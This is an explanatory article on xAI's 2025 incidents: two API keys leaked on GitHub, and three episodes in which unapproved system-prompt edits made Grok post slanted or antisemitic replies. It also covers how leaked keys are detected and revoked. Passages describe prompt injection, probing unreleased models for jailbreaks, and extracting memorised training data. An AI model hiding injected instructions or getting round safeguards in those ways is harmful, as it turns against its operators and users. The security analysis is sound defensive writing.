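# Leaked API keys and unauthorized system-prompt changes at xAI

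## xAI, API keys and system prompts: the background

xAI is the American artificial intelligence company that develops the chatbot Grok. Elon Musk founded it and controls it. In the first seven months of 2025 the company had five public incidents that turned on short pieces of text. An xAI employee and, later, a US government staffer each published a working key to its language models on GitHub, an online platform where people store and share code. In three other episodes Grok gave slanted or offensive answers after changes to the standing instructions that xAI supplies to it. xAI said that nobody had approved the changes of February and May, and it blamed the July episode on an update that brought back old instructions.

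### The company and its products

Grok first appeared in November 2023. According to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Musk wanted an alternative to chatbots he considered left-leaning. People can use Grok through its own website and apps, but it is most visible as the @grok account on the social network X. Users tag the account in a post, often with a question such as whether a claim is true, and it replies publicly in the same thread.

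*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) dates this feature to March 7, 2025. In its sample of 169,137 exchanges from the following twelve weeks, about 80% of requests were replies to an existing post. Use grew quickly. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues) counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on @grok in the last seven days of August 2025, shortly after xAI had opened the feature to all X users. It also found that Grok answered only about 62% of requests, and that half of its replies had 20 or fewer views after two days. A single bad reply therefore usually reaches few people, but a fault in the instructions behind all the replies can show up in thousands of public threads within hours.

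xAI also sells access to its models to software developers, through an application programming interface, or API. This is a service to which a program, rather than a person at a keyboard, sends requests over the internet. A developer might use it to sort customer complaints or to put a chatbot on a shop's website.

xAI has changed its name and owner several times. It bought X in March 2025, according to Wikipedia's *SpaceXAI* (2026), and a parent company called XAI Holdings then owned both businesses, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026). SpaceX took it over in February 2026, as Condon and O'Brien (2026) reported in *‘Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale’*. SpaceXAI began as a division of SpaceX on May 6, 2026, according to Wikipedia, and the company's account on X took the new name on July 6, according to Gizmodo (2026).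 On October 4, Musk said that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, after President Donald Trump had called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence", as Chu (2026) reported in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*. By the end of that month, the new name was in use in a sales scheme called the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network, which Kovar (2026) describes in *SpaceX Launches Grok AI Partner Program*. All five incidents of 2025 took place while the company was still called xAI, so that name fits them best. Grok's features had roughly 117 million monthly users in March 2026, according to a SpaceX filing cited in EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026).

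### API keys, and how they become public

An API key is a long, random string of characters that a company issues to an account holder. A company that sells access to a model uses the key to identify which account to bill for each request and which models that account may use. The holder's program sends the key with every request, and the company's server uses it to find the account and carries out the request on that account's behalf.

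The server usually checks only the key, without requiring a password or a code from a phone. It cannot tell whether the key was sent by the person who received it or by a stranger who copied it. Some providers let customers restrict a key to certain models or internet addresses, but a key without such limits works from anywhere. GitGuardian, a firm that searches public code for exposed secrets, said the first leaked xAI key worked "with the identity of the user", according to the computer security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025).

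The harm a stolen key can do depends on the account it belongs to. With an ordinary customer's key, a stranger can use the public models at the customer's expense. An employee's key may give access to unreleased models, as the first leaked key did. Either key gives the stranger inference access, meaning the ability to send a model questions and get answers. Inference access is more limited than having a copy of the model, which the stranger could keep using after the company cut off access.

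Keys leak mostly because the easiest place to put one is in the program itself. The following lines, with an invented key, are the start of a small Python script that uses xAI's API:

```python
from xai_sdk import Client
client = Client(api_key="xai-FAKE-1234-EXAMPLE-5678")
chat = client.chat.create(model="grok-3")
```

The first line loads xAI's software library. The second connects to the service and contains the key in plain text. The third opens a conversation with a model. The script runs without errors or warnings, so its author has no particular reason to look at the second line again.

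A key written into a script can leak when the author shares the script. Most programmers keep their work in Git, a program that records successive versions of a project. To save a version, the author makes a commit, which is a snapshot of the project's files labeled with a name, a time and an identifying code, and linked to the previous snapshot. The author then "pushes" the commits to the project's repository, or storage space, on GitHub. If the repository is public, anyone can read the script, and automated programs that scan GitHub for new keys can find the one in it.

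Suppose the author notices an hour later, replaces the key with the word "REMOVED" and pushes a second commit. A visitor who opens the script sees the clean version, but Git keeps the first snapshot. The visitor can open it in a couple of clicks, or compare the two versions and see the deleted line marked as a deletion. Anyone who copies the repository normally receives its whole history. The author can rewrite the history or delete the repository, but neither step affects copies that other people have already made.

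A leaked key remains dangerous until the issuer revokes it, which makes the key stop working. The exposure window therefore runs from publication to revocation, even if the file containing the key is changed or deleted in between.

The usual precaution is to keep the key out of the code. When the script runs, it reads the key from a setting on the author's computer or from a separate settings file, which the author adds to a list of files Git should ignore. An author who forgets to add it, and tells Git to save everything in the folder, publishes the settings file together with the key.

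### System prompts, and how @grok produces a reply

A language model takes in text and generates a continuation of it. When a person types a question to a chatbot, the operator's software puts a system prompt in front of it. This prompt contains standing instructions on what the chatbot is, how it should answer and what it should avoid. The software sends the prompt with every request, so an edit takes effect as soon as the new text is live. It doesn't require retraining the model, which can take weeks and a lot of computing power.

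*Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of political bias in language models, includes the system prompt for Grok 4, a model that xAI released in July 2025. A good part of the prompt is routine information about which apps and subscription plans include which version of Grok, but other lines directly affect what Grok will say about the world. Users normally don't see the prompt. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of how people regard system prompts, points out that several parties can change a prompt at any time without the user knowing. It gives as an example the edits that xAI made in one week to the prompt for its "Ask Grok" function.

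xAI does not write each prompt out in full. It uses prompt templates, fixed texts with slots that software fills in for each request. The simplest slot holds the current date. A template can also contain conditions, so that a line about searching the web, for instance, drops out when search is off. In May 2025 xAI published a set of these files on GitHub under the name grok-prompts, and a repost on a Chinese developer site, Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版,Chat、Search、DeepSearch 全功能通通带回家!* (2025), preserves their English text. There are separate templates for the chat assistant, for a research mode called DeepSearch, for a button that explains a post and for the @grok account.

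In outline, a reply by @grok comes about like this:

1. A user tags @grok in a post, usually in answer to somebody else's post.
2. Software collects the post and material around it, including search results, and produces an analysis.
3. The software copies the user's question into one slot of the template and the analysis into another. The rest of the template is fixed text on language, length, tone and the treatment of sources.
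4. The model receives the completed text and generates a reply, which the @grok account posts in the thread.

The published template is direct evidence for the third step. In it, xAI also instructs Grok to treat the results of the analysis as "a first-pass internet search" and to keep them separate from its own beliefs. The template doesn't show how the second step selects its material, and the published wording may not always have been the wording in use. The programmer Willison (2025) noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that xAI updated the GitHub files by hand, and that a line xAI blamed for the July episode did not appear in the files' history. The files are therefore better evidence of how xAI builds its prompts than of what a prompt contained on a given day.

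Other people's words can also shape a reply, because they are part of the text the model receives. A statement from the @grok account on July 12, 2025, partly attributed that month's offensive posts to an instruction to match the tone of the conversation, which led Grok to follow the tone of threads that were already hateful (quoted in Willison, 2025). Search results can have a similar effect. In another fault, xAI explained, users asked Grok 4 for its surname. It has none, so it searched the internet, found a viral joke about Grok's earlier posts and answered "MechaHitler" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

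The system prompt matters more than any one thread because it is present every time. Suppose a city library runs a chatbot with the system prompt "You are the library's assistant. Answer in two sentences." An employee, worried by a local rumour, adds, "The claim that the old bridge is unsafe is disputed, so always mention both views." The employee is thinking of people who ask about the bridge, but nothing in the sentence limits it to them, and the software now sends it with every question. Someone who asks for the opening hours or a good crime novel may also be told that engineers disagree about the bridge. If the employee had written "if someone asks about the bridge" instead of "always", most readers would never have noticed the change.

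Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Czopek that one sentence can fundamentally change how a chatbot responds. xAI has also used small wording changes to correct Grok's behaviour. Willison records that the company added a line requiring independent analysis to stop Grok 4 from looking up Musk's opinions before giving its own, and later strengthened a neighbouring instruction with the words "even when asked".

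### Why the two need different controls

An API key takes up part of one line and a system prompt rarely runs to more than a few pages, but one person can do a great deal with either, with very little effort. If an employee pastes a key into a public file, anyone who finds it gets that employee's access, and adding a sentence to @grok's template changes the instructions for every later reply. In a post that Willison quotes, xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin wrote that the employee behind the February change acted "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation".

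An API key is a risk if the wrong person reads it, so controls on keys govern who receives a key, which models it gives access to, when it expires, and how fast the company can cancel it. Cancelling a key makes every copy worthless at once, so nobody has to track the copies down. This prevents all future misuse of the key but cannot undo what a stranger has already done with it.

The main danger with a system prompt is that the wrong person could change it. Reading it does little harm, and xAI has chosen to publish its own. Change control is the set of rules and technical barriers that determine who can alter a live system, what checks a change must pass and what record is kept. It includes code review, in which someone other than the author checks a change before it takes effect, and rollback, the ability to return to an earlier version when a change goes wrong. In one respect, prompts are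 harder to review than ordinary programs. Faulty code often crashes or fails an automatic test, but a badly judged English sentence causes no error, so the reviewer has to imagine how it will affect replies to unrelated questions. Rollback stops further bad replies, but the earlier ones stay on X until somebody deletes them.

Leaked API keys and unauthorized prompt changes need separate controls. An employee can still upload a key to a personal GitHub repository when prompt changes are strictly reviewed, and revoking leaked keys quickly doesn't stop someone with legitimate access to the prompt file from editing it alone.

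### The incidents of 2025

The dates of the three Grok episodes follow Czopek and xAI's own statements. Those of the first leak come from KrebsOnSecurity.

| Date in 2025 | Text involved | Incident |
|---|---|---|
| About February 23 | System prompt | Users find an instruction to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. |
| March 2 to April 30 | API key | A key that an xAI employee published on GitHub remains usable after a warning to the employee. |
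| May 14–15 | System prompt | @grok brings up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on unrelated subjects. |
| July 7–8 | System prompt | @grok posts antisemitic comments and praise of Hitler after an update. |
| July 13 | API key | A US government staffer publishes a working xAI key on GitHub. |

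## The two xAI keys published on GitHub in 2025

### An xAI employee's key, March to May

The first key became public when a member of xAI's technical staff uploaded a project to GitHub with the key in its .env settings file. On March 2, 2025, GitGuardian's scanners found the key and automatically emailed the employee a warning, one of hundreds sent to developers at about the same time. The employee's address ended in x.ai, a sign that the key came from inside the company, but nobody at GitGuardian investigated further, and the key stayed online. Nobody has said publicly whether the employee read the warning.

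About two months later, Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys independently found the same key. He announced the find on LinkedIn and tagged GitGuardian, whose researchers checked the key and found that it still worked. They looked for a suitable contact for several hours, then wrote to xAI's safety address at 11 a.m. Eastern time on April 30 with the details the company needed to identify the key and the account.

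xAI replied 12 hours later and asked GitGuardian to submit the report to its bug bounty program at HackerOne. A bug bounty program pays outsiders who report security faults, and HackerOne runs such programs for other companies. GitGuardian was not looking for a reward and regarded the referral as a delay. A few hours after the reply, however, the repository disappeared from GitHub and the key stopped working. xAI did not tell GitGuardian about either step. When KrebsOnSecurity broke the story on May 1, it mentioned only the repository's removal, so the evidence that the key itself stopped working comes from GitGuardian's own account.

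Based on those times, the key stopped working early on May 1, about 60 days after the first warning, which went only to the employee who had made the mistake. After GitGuardian e-mailed the company, the key worked for less than a day, although Caturegli's public post may have sped up xAI's response as much as the e-mail did. Neither xAI nor the employee responded to KrebsOnSecurity's request for comment.

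### What the employee's key opened

The account behind the key could use models available to any paying customer, such as grok-2-1212, and models that xAI had not released. GitGuardian gave four examples of unreleased models: grok-2.5V, which appeared to be an unreleased version; research-grok-2p5v-1018, a development model; and two private models, tweet-rejector and grok-spacex-2024-11-04. The firm told KrebsOnSecurity that the key gave access to at least 60 fine-tuned and private models in total. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, such as a company's own documents. This adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers.

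GitGuardian hasn't explained how it arrived at 60, but counting the models may have been easy, because a program can request a list of them from xAI's service. The Docs.rs documentation for one independently written software library describes a command that retrieves every model "accessible with the current API key". Anyone who found the key could therefore have learned the models' names without querying any of them. The names alone would have interested a competitor, since they indicated that xAI had a version 2.5 in development and had built something for SpaceX.

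They are also nearly all the public evidence of what the private models contained. Eric Fourrier of GitGuardian told KrebsOnSecurity that xAI appeared to have fine-tuned some of the models on SpaceX data and others on Tesla data. He added that xAI surely did not intend to expose such a model. GitGuardian was more careful in its own later account, writing that it had stopped investigating once it saw the list and could "only speculate" about the training data.

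Fourrier's remark is therefore an inference, presumably from the models' names. xAI might have trained grok-spacex-2024-11-04 on confidential engineering reports, or equally on staff handbooks or customers' questions about satellite internet. None of the names that GitGuardian published includes Tesla, so outsiders have even less evidence about Tesla data. The claim is plausible, and Caturegli also thought xAI had probably trained the private models on proprietary data, but nobody has published an answer from one of them that would confirm it.

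### Marko Elez's key, July

On July 13, 2025, Marko Elez uploaded a script named agent.py to GitHub with a working xAI key in it. Elez was a 25-year-old software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Musk had led in the Trump administration. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported the next day that GitGuardian had detected this key too. Caturegli e-mailed Elez, and the repository disappeared shortly afterwards, but Caturegli found that the key still worked.

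The key uploaded in July gave access to at least 52 models. The newest, grok-4-0709, was dated July 9, four days before the upload. Some coverage made the models sound more secret than the original KrebsOnSecurity report did. Tom's Guide's *A leaked xAI security key could put your data at risk* called all 52 private, and the trade publication CPO Magazine described them as still in development. KrebsOnSecurity had written only that xAI used them, and the only model it named matches the newly released Grok 4. Some of the others may well have been internal, but it is not known how many, or how many were also among the 60 or more models that the employee's key had opened in the spring.

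A second error is attributing the spring leak to DOGE. KrebsOnSecurity's July report described the person behind it as "another DOGE employee", and CPO Magazine made the same attribution. This contradicts KrebsOnSecurity's May 1 report, which identified the person as a technical staff member at xAI, and it does not fit the x.ai address that GitGuardian found on the commit. No published evidence connects that employee with the government.

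It is also unclear when Elez's key stopped working. CPO Magazine repeated that it was still live the day after publication. *DOGE staffer with access to Americans’ personal data leaked private xAI API key* (Whittaker, 2025) brought the story to a wider audience on July 15 but did not settle the question. KrebsOnSecurity's archive of xAI stories lists the reports of May and July 2025 and no follow-up. xAI may have cancelled the key within hours of the press coverage, or much later. The public record suggests the key was exposed for at least about a day but gives no upper limit.

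### Elez's government access

The July leak attracted more attention than the spring one, largely because Elez's other work had given him access to sensitive systems at several federal agencies in the preceding months.

Treasury officials gave Elez access to the department's payment systems. During a supervised session, the Treasury "mistakenly" gave Elez permission to change data as well as read it, according to court filings summarised in a Fortune article on Elez's return to government (Nolan, 2025). One official said the department had promptly corrected the error and that an initial investigation had found no unauthorized actions. Another said Elez had broken Treasury policy by e-mailing a spreadsheet of personal information to two members of the administration, unencrypted and without approval. Elez resigned in early February after a report linked him to racist social media posts. The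 Treasury discovered the e-mail when it examined his account and laptop after the resignation, according to Fortune (2025).

Elez soon returned to government at the Social Security Administration. From March 5, Elez also worked at the Department of Health and Human Services, with access to a national directory of newly hired workers and an accounting system for Medicare and Medicaid payments. The Department of Labor gave Elez access to four more systems, including unemployment insurance data. KrebsOnSecurity reported that Elez also held posts at the Department of Homeland Security and two of its agencies, and had access to the immigration courts' case system.

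An xAI key does not give access to any of these systems, and there are no reports that agent.py contained a government password. Caturegli argued that a developer who can't keep an API key private may be handling government data just as carelessly. The Treasury e-mail gives that argument some support, but the mistaken permission does not, because the Treasury made the error and found no misuse.

Nobody has linked Elez's key to any system built for the Department of Defense, although Gabrielle Hempel of the security company Exabeam told CPO Magazine that he had leaked keys for models "now embedded in defense infrastructure". xAI had announced a contract with the department, worth up to $200 million, on July 14, the day after the upload. The contract was an agreement to begin using Grok.

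### How Elez might have obtained the key

No report explains why Elez, a government employee, had a key to dozens of xAI's models, but the best clue is his earlier career. In February 2025, Business Insider's *Marko Elez, who left DOGE amid social media controversy, worked for xAI* (2025) reported that an internal organisation chart listed him as an active xAI employee with the title "X Corp Partner". He had also worked for SpaceX and X. After Business Insider asked about the listing, xAI deactivated his e-mail account.

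Elez may have received the key while working for xAI and kept it. If so, xAI closed the e-mail account in February but left the key working until at least July. This is possible even though the list includes a model from July. xAI's *Using Management API*, a guide for business customers last updated in November 2026, says that an account can limit a key to named models or give it every model available to the account's team. A key with the broader setting would normally pick up new models as xAI added them. If xAI's keys already worked this way in 2025, an old key could have opened grok-4-0709 four days after the model was created.

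xAI could also have issued the key for Elez's government work, or a former colleague could have passed it on. KrebsOnSecurity's May report cites a Reuters story that DOGE had used Grok heavily, though Reuters could not establish how. The explanation matters because each possibility points to a different weakness. A leftover key would mean that xAI did not cancel all of a worker's access on departure. A key issued for government use would raise the question of why it opened so many models, and a borrowed one would mean that somebody at xAI had shared a credential.

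No published report describes what the script agent.py did or whether Elez wrote it for the government, though programmers often use the word "agent" for software that has a language model carry out a task in several steps. Elez did not respond to KrebsOnSecurity. Wired later found it unclear where Elez had gone after DOGE, as quoted in Lambert's *Where the DOGE Operatives Are Now*.

### What a finder could do

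Either key gave its finder inference access, and the simplest use of that is free computing. xAI's guide gives an example of a key limited to 100 requests a minute. At that rate, a finder could send 144,000 requests a day, or about 8.6 million over the 60 days the employee's key remained usable. Nobody has published the limits on either leaked key, so these figures only give a sense of scale. Use of the employee's key would presumably have taken up computing time at xAI's own expense. Nobody knows who would have paid for use of Elez's key.

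Access to unreleased models is more useful to an attacker than free use of public ones. Someone who can query a model before its release can look for prompts that defeat its safeguards and save them for launch day. A specialised internal model might also be useful. What tweet-rejector did is not public, but if it accepted or rejected posts on X, as its name suggests, a spammer could submit a hundred wordings of the same advertisement and post only those it accepted, without risking accounts by testing them on the live platform.

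Someone who found a key could also collect answers in bulk and use them to train another model, which is known as distillation. xAI forbids customers to use its API to develop or run a competing service, according to the *Enterprise FAQs* published under its later name, SpaceXSI. A stranger using someone else's key has not agreed to those terms, and xAI would see the requests coming from the key owner's account.

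The most serious possibility is that someone who found a key could extract traces of a private model's training data. Language models sometimes memorise passages and can reproduce them. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested this on four commercial models, including Grok 3. The researchers recovered training text from Grok 3 without a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards). They extracted two entire novels almost word for word from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Runs on that model often cost more than $100 each, a bill the account holder would pay if the key were stolen.

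It would be harder to do the same with confidential company documents. The researchers had copies of the books, so they could check each passage against the original. Someone who found a key and asked grok-spacex-2024-11-04 about a rocket engine would have had no original to check against, and language models can invent convincing technical details. Models also tend to memorise text that appears often in their training data, such as passages from a famous novel, while an internal memo may appear only once. GitGuardian's statement that careful questioning "could have led to" the disclosure of companies' intellectual property reasonably describes the risk, but only an extracted document would show that anyone could have done it with these models.

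### Could an attacker "tweak" the model?

Carole Winqwist, GitGuardian's chief marketing officer, made a stronger claim to KrebsOnSecurity: that an attacker could use the access for prompt injection, "to tweak the (LLM) model to serve their purposes", or to try to plant code in the supply chain. A key to a model's API doesn't make all of these attacks possible.

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a model will process, so that it follows them instead of its operator's. Someone with a key has little need to do this in a private conversation, where they already write the whole prompt. But they could use the key to test hidden instructions on an internal model, then place the successful ones in posts or web pages that xAI's live systems were likely to process. Winqwist's warning holds up in this case, although the attack on the live system would be a separate step that didn't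 require the key.

To change the model itself, an attacker would have to alter its weights or the instructions that xAI supplies with everyone's requests. An ordinary query does neither. The service uses the existing weights to generate a reply and doesn't update them. If the attacker includes the instruction "always recommend my shop", it affects only the answers in the attacker's own conversation, because other customers' requests don't contain it.

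A key might let someone alter a model in two ways. A service can offer an operation that trains a model on material the customer uploads, but nobody has reported that either leaked key permitted this. A company can also train later models on the requests it receives, so an attacker could try to influence those models by sending large amounts of slanted text. SpaceXSI's *Security*, a help page last updated in October 2026, states that xAI never trains on API inputs or outputs without the customer's explicit permission. That statement was made after the leaks and concerns customers, so an employee's internal account in early 2025 may have had other rules. Even so, there is no evidence that anyone could have altered a model with these keys.

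The supply chain attack would require permission to change software that xAI or its customers install, which an API key for querying models doesn't grant. A .env file can contain several credentials, and Winqwist's scenario would have been much more realistic if this one had also held a password for a code repository, but GitGuardian mentions only the xAI key. If the rules in xAI's current guide applied at the time, an ordinary key would not have let someone take over the account either. Creating or deleting keys requires a separate management key, so a thief could not have created a spare to use after xAI cancelled the original.

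Neither key explains the three Grok episodes of 2025. Someone who found either key could not have used it to edit @grok's system prompt, and the dates do not fit. Users noticed the February change about a week before GitGuardian detected the employee's key, the May episode came two weeks after that key stopped working, and the July posts appeared before Elez uploaded the other key.

Winqwist also spoke of "direct access to the model", but neither GitGuardian nor KrebsOnSecurity reported that anyone could download a copy of any model's weights. This limits the damage considerably, since anyone who found the employee's key would have lost access to grok-2.5V and the other models on May 1.

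### User and government data

Caturegli told KrebsOnSecurity that nothing indicated that the employee's key gave access to federal government or user data. KrebsOnSecurity nevertheless discussed the leak alongside DOGE's use of AI. It cited a Washington Post report that DOGE staff had fed Department of Education data into AI tools, and the Post's warning that this gives the data to the tools' operators. The leaked keys could have exposed government records only if government staff had sent them to xAI and xAI had used them to train a model that one of the keys could access. No published evidence indicates that either happened.

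Caturegli's assurance was about the employee's key. No public statement about Elez's key is equally explicit, but the same technical limits should apply if it was an ordinary API key.

Stored files are a possible exception. xAI's 2026 help page describes features that let customers keep documents and past conversations on xAI's servers and refer to them in later requests. A thief with a key from an account that uses those features might be able to obtain private documents directly, without having to extract memorised text from a model. None of the reports on the 2025 leaks mentions stored files, and the accounts may not have had any.

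### Evidence of misuse

Nobody has published evidence that a stranger exploited either key. Wiz's *xAI leaked API key* (2025), an entry in a cloud security company's database of incidents, classes the spring leak as research that ended in responsible disclosure, meaning that the finders reported the problem to xAI. The entry relies on KrebsOnSecurity's report, so it adds no independent evidence of what others may have done. Besides GitGuardian, at least one outsider, Caturegli, found the employee's key while it was live, and others could have found it the same way without saying so.

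Only xAI's own records could settle the matter, and the company has published no account of either leak. Those records may also have been incomplete. xAI states on its help page that it keeps API requests and responses for 30 days to investigate suspected abuse, then deletes them automatically. If that rule already applied in spring 2025 and covered employees' accounts, then by May 1 xAI had deleted the contents of any request sent before about April 1. An investigator could have read what strangers asked during the second half of the exposure but not during the first. Billing or usage totals might have been kept longer and shown whether traffic on the account had suddenly risen, but xAI has not released them.

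## How leaked keys are found, reported and revoked

GitGuardian found the xAI employee's key on March 2, 2025, but the key still worked at the end of April. Strangers can use a leaked key until someone cancels it. Before that can happen, somebody has to recognise the string as a key, check that it works and tell a person who can cancel it.

### Recognising a key

Secret scanning is the automated search of code for strings that look like keys or passwords. It works best on keys with a fixed format. The sample key in GitGuardian's *X AI API Key*, a page about the firm's detector for these keys, starts with "xai-" and continues with 80 random letters and digits. A programmer could describe that format with a short search pattern, called a regular expression:

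```
xai-[A-Za-z0-9]{80}
```

A scanner with this pattern finds every place in a file where "xai-" is followed by 80 letters or digits. It would ignore an invented key such as "xai-FAKE-1234-EXAMPLE-5678", which is too short and contains extra hyphens.

Many passwords and older keys have no fixed beginning, so scanners also measure how random a string looks. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, in bits per character:

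H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is character i's share of the string. A row of identical letters has an entropy of zero. The placeholder "your-api-key-here" has about 3.3 bits, because several characters repeat, and the 80 random characters in GitGuardian's sample key have about 5.1. A scanner that flags anything above 4.5 bits would catch the key and skip the placeholder. It would also flag harmless strings that look random, such as a picture stored as text, so entropy alone produces many false alarms.

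Companies that issue keys can make them easier to recognise. GitHub's guide for these companies, *Secret scanning partner program*, recommends a unique prefix, a highly random body and a 32-bit checksum. The checksum is a few characters that the issuer calculates from the rest of the key, so a scanner can repeat the calculation and discard any string that doesn't match. A random string would pass about once in 4.3 billion tries.

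GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* listed 532 patterns for particular companies' secrets in November 2026. GitHub also uses an AI model to look for ordinary passwords, which follow no pattern.

### Checking that the key works

A string with the right format may be an inactive key or an example from a manual. To find out whether it works, a scanner can use it to send the issuer a harmless request, such as one for the list of available models, and see whether the server accepts it. GitHub calls this a validity check.

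Checking whether leaked keys still work saves security teams a lot of wasted effort. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to other software, but only 2,117 of them (8.8%) were valid.

### Telling the person who made the mistake

The automatic warning to the xAI employee was one of many that GitGuardian e-mailed to commit authors in 2025. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) gives the total as 2.5 million, 47% more than the year before. GitHub shows its own alerts to the repository's owner in the repository's security tab.

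It makes sense to contact the author first, because the key usually belongs to the author's own account and the author can cancel it. But many authors don't read the message or don't know what to do about it. In autumn 2025 Truffle Security, which makes software for finding secrets, scanned two of GitHub's competitors, GitLab and Bitbucket, and found about 22,000 working secrets. The company's *Leaked and Still Live* reports that most of the developers who tried to fix the problem had overwritten the file, deleted the repository or rewritten its history, none of which cancels the key.

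A warning sent only to the author doesn't reach the employer, even when the author used a company address, as the xAI employee did. GitHub has since built public monitoring, which shows a company the public leaks connected with its members or its verified internet domains (GitHub, *Improvements to secret scanning and public monitoring*, 2026). The employer then learns of a leak in an employee's personal repository even if the employee ignores every warning.

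When GitGuardian tried to reach xAI in April, it had trouble finding a contact address. Many companies publish a file called security.txt on their websites to tell outsiders where to report security problems. GitGuardian found none on xAI's main site. The social network X had one, but it had expired in January 2024 and pointed to the bug bounty program that GitGuardian wanted to avoid.

### Telling the issuer

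GitHub also runs a partner program that sends leaked keys straight to the companies that issued them, because an issuer can cancel a key without waiting for the author. The issuer gives GitHub a pattern for its keys and the address of a server for receiving reports. When GitHub finds a match in public, it sends that server the key, the type of key and the web address where it found the match. The server checks GitHub's digital signature to confirm the report is genuine. The program covers code, comments, issue reports, wikis and packages on the software library npm, so it can catch a key that someone pastes into a question about a bug.

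According to GitHub's documentation, the issuer then decides how to respond and can cancel the key, issue a replacement or contact the owner. GitHub recommends treating every reported key as compromised but doesn't require anyone to cancel it.

OpenAI joined in June 2021. GitHub (2021) wrote that the whole process, including disabling the key and notifying its owner, took just a few seconds. Anthropic joined on similar terms in August 2024, according to GitHub (2024). xAI, a much younger company, was not yet a partner when its employee's key leaked, and GitHub began recognising xAI keys as a type only around the time that leak ended.

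| GitHub's coverage of xAI keys | Date | Relation to the 2025 leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the keys | Announced May 19, 2025 | 18 days after the employee's key stopped working |
| Checks whether a key still works | July 22, 2025 | 9 days after Elez uploaded a key |
| Blocks uploads that contain a key | Announced August 5, 2025 | 23 days after Elez's upload |
| Lists xAI as a partner | By October 2025 | Less than three months after Elez's upload |

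GitHub's *Secret Protection expands default pattern support (May 2025)* (2025) gives the May date and covers patterns added over the previous month, so GitHub might have recognised the employee's key in the key's last days, but not when GitGuardian found it. At first GitHub offered only one kind of response for xAI keys, apparently the alert to the repository's owner. The July date is from GitHub's *Secret scanning adds validity checks for over 40 secret detectors* (2025).

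The August change concerned push protection, a GitHub feature that blocks an upload containing a secret it recognises. If the block works, the key never becomes public and nobody has to revoke it, but a developer can override the block. GitHub's *Secret Protection expands default pattern support and adds additional validators* (2025) announced the change along with other updates from the previous two months, so GitHub could have switched the block on shortly before Elez's upload. Elez would then have had to override it, but no report mentions this.

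xAI had joined GitHub's partner program by October at the latest, when *secret scanning パターンについて*, the Japanese edition of GitHub's list of patterns, included it among the partners. Elez's key still worked after the repository had disappeared, which suggests that automatic cancellation was not in place in mid-July, or that it failed. SpaceXSI now tells customers that it disables any key GitHub reports and emails the owner. Under that arrangement, if a leak like the one in March happened again, disabling the key would no longer depend on whether an employee reads a warning.

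### Revoking the key

A key's owner can cancel it in a few clicks in xAI's web console, either by disabling it, which the owner can reverse, or by deleting it permanently. *Accounts and Authorization*, xAI's technical reference for managing keys, also describes rotation, which replaces the secret and permanently invalidates the old one.

The hard part of revoking a key is knowing what will break. Suppose a shop's website, its stock system and an employee's weekly report all use the same key. If the shop rotates the key, all three stop working until each has the new one. A careful owner would create a second key, move the three programs to it one by one, and then disable the old key. That is good practice for routine replacement, but after a leak it gives a thief extra hours or days. The Security Ledger (2026) describes companies that hesitate to cancel exposed credentials because they fear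 an outage.

A leaked key can keep working after the public copy is taken down. In May 2026 a contractor for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) exposed passwords and keys in a public repository. The repository came down within hours of the press report, but Ayrey reports in *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live* that a credential with permission to change the agency's code still worked two days later. Elez's key also kept working after its repository came down.

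Even a quick cancellation may take a moment to reach every server. xAI runs its models on several groups of servers, and its reference includes a command for checking whether a key has reached each group. A cancellation presumably has to spread the same way, although xAI doesn't say how long that usually takes.

### Calculating the exposure window

The exposure window is the sum of three delays:

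W = D + R + A

D is the detection time, from when the key is published until somebody finds it. R is the routing time, from when the key is found until the team responsible for cancelling it is told. A is the action time, from then until the key stops working.

For the employee's key, the published dates give a minimum:

- Detection: at least 0 days. GitGuardian has not published the time of the upload, but it scans GitHub continuously, so the true figure may be very small.
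- Routing: 59 days, from the automatic warning on March 2 until GitGuardian wrote to the company on April 30.
- Action: more than 12 hours. xAI took that long to reply, and the key stopped working a few hours later.

The key kept working for at least 59.5 days after its discovery, and about 99% of that delay arose because GitGuardian's first e-mail didn't go to xAI's security staff. If it had, and they had reacted as they did in April, the key would have worked for less than a day after its discovery. Even if xAI had cancelled the key the moment GitGuardian's April message arrived, the delay would still have been 59 days.

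According to xAI's reference, each key is tied to the user who created it, and users can disable their own keys, so the employee could probably have cancelled this one on March 2. The 59 days could therefore be counted as inaction, since the warning reached somebody able to act within minutes. Either way, the weakness was that the company's response depended on one person noticing one e-mail.

xAI had ways to avoid that dependence. It could have searched public code for its own "xai-" prefix, as GitGuardian did, or asked GitHub to forward leaked keys, as Anthropic had done about six months before GitGuardian found this one. Caturegli told KrebsOnSecurity that such a long exposure pointed to "weak key management and insufficient internal monitoring". The dates support the part about monitoring. They don't show how xAI managed its other keys.

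### Limiting the damage in advance

An expiry date is the simplest precaution that works even if nobody notices the leak. A key that expires 30 days after its creation can be misused for at most 30 days, and if it leaks at a random point in its life, it has an average of 15 days left. The employee's key existed by March 2, so a 30-day limit would have disabled it by April 1 at the latest, at least a month earlier than it actually stopped working. xAI's reference includes an optional expiry time for each key, after which the server rejects the key.

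Optional expiry limits are easy to forget, so some companies let an administrator impose them. The French developer Mistral lets an organisation set a maximum lifetime in days for new keys. According to Mistral AI's *API key expiration policy*, this limit is off by default and does not apply to existing keys. An administrator who turns it on therefore still has to find old keys that never expire, such as one that a former employee kept.

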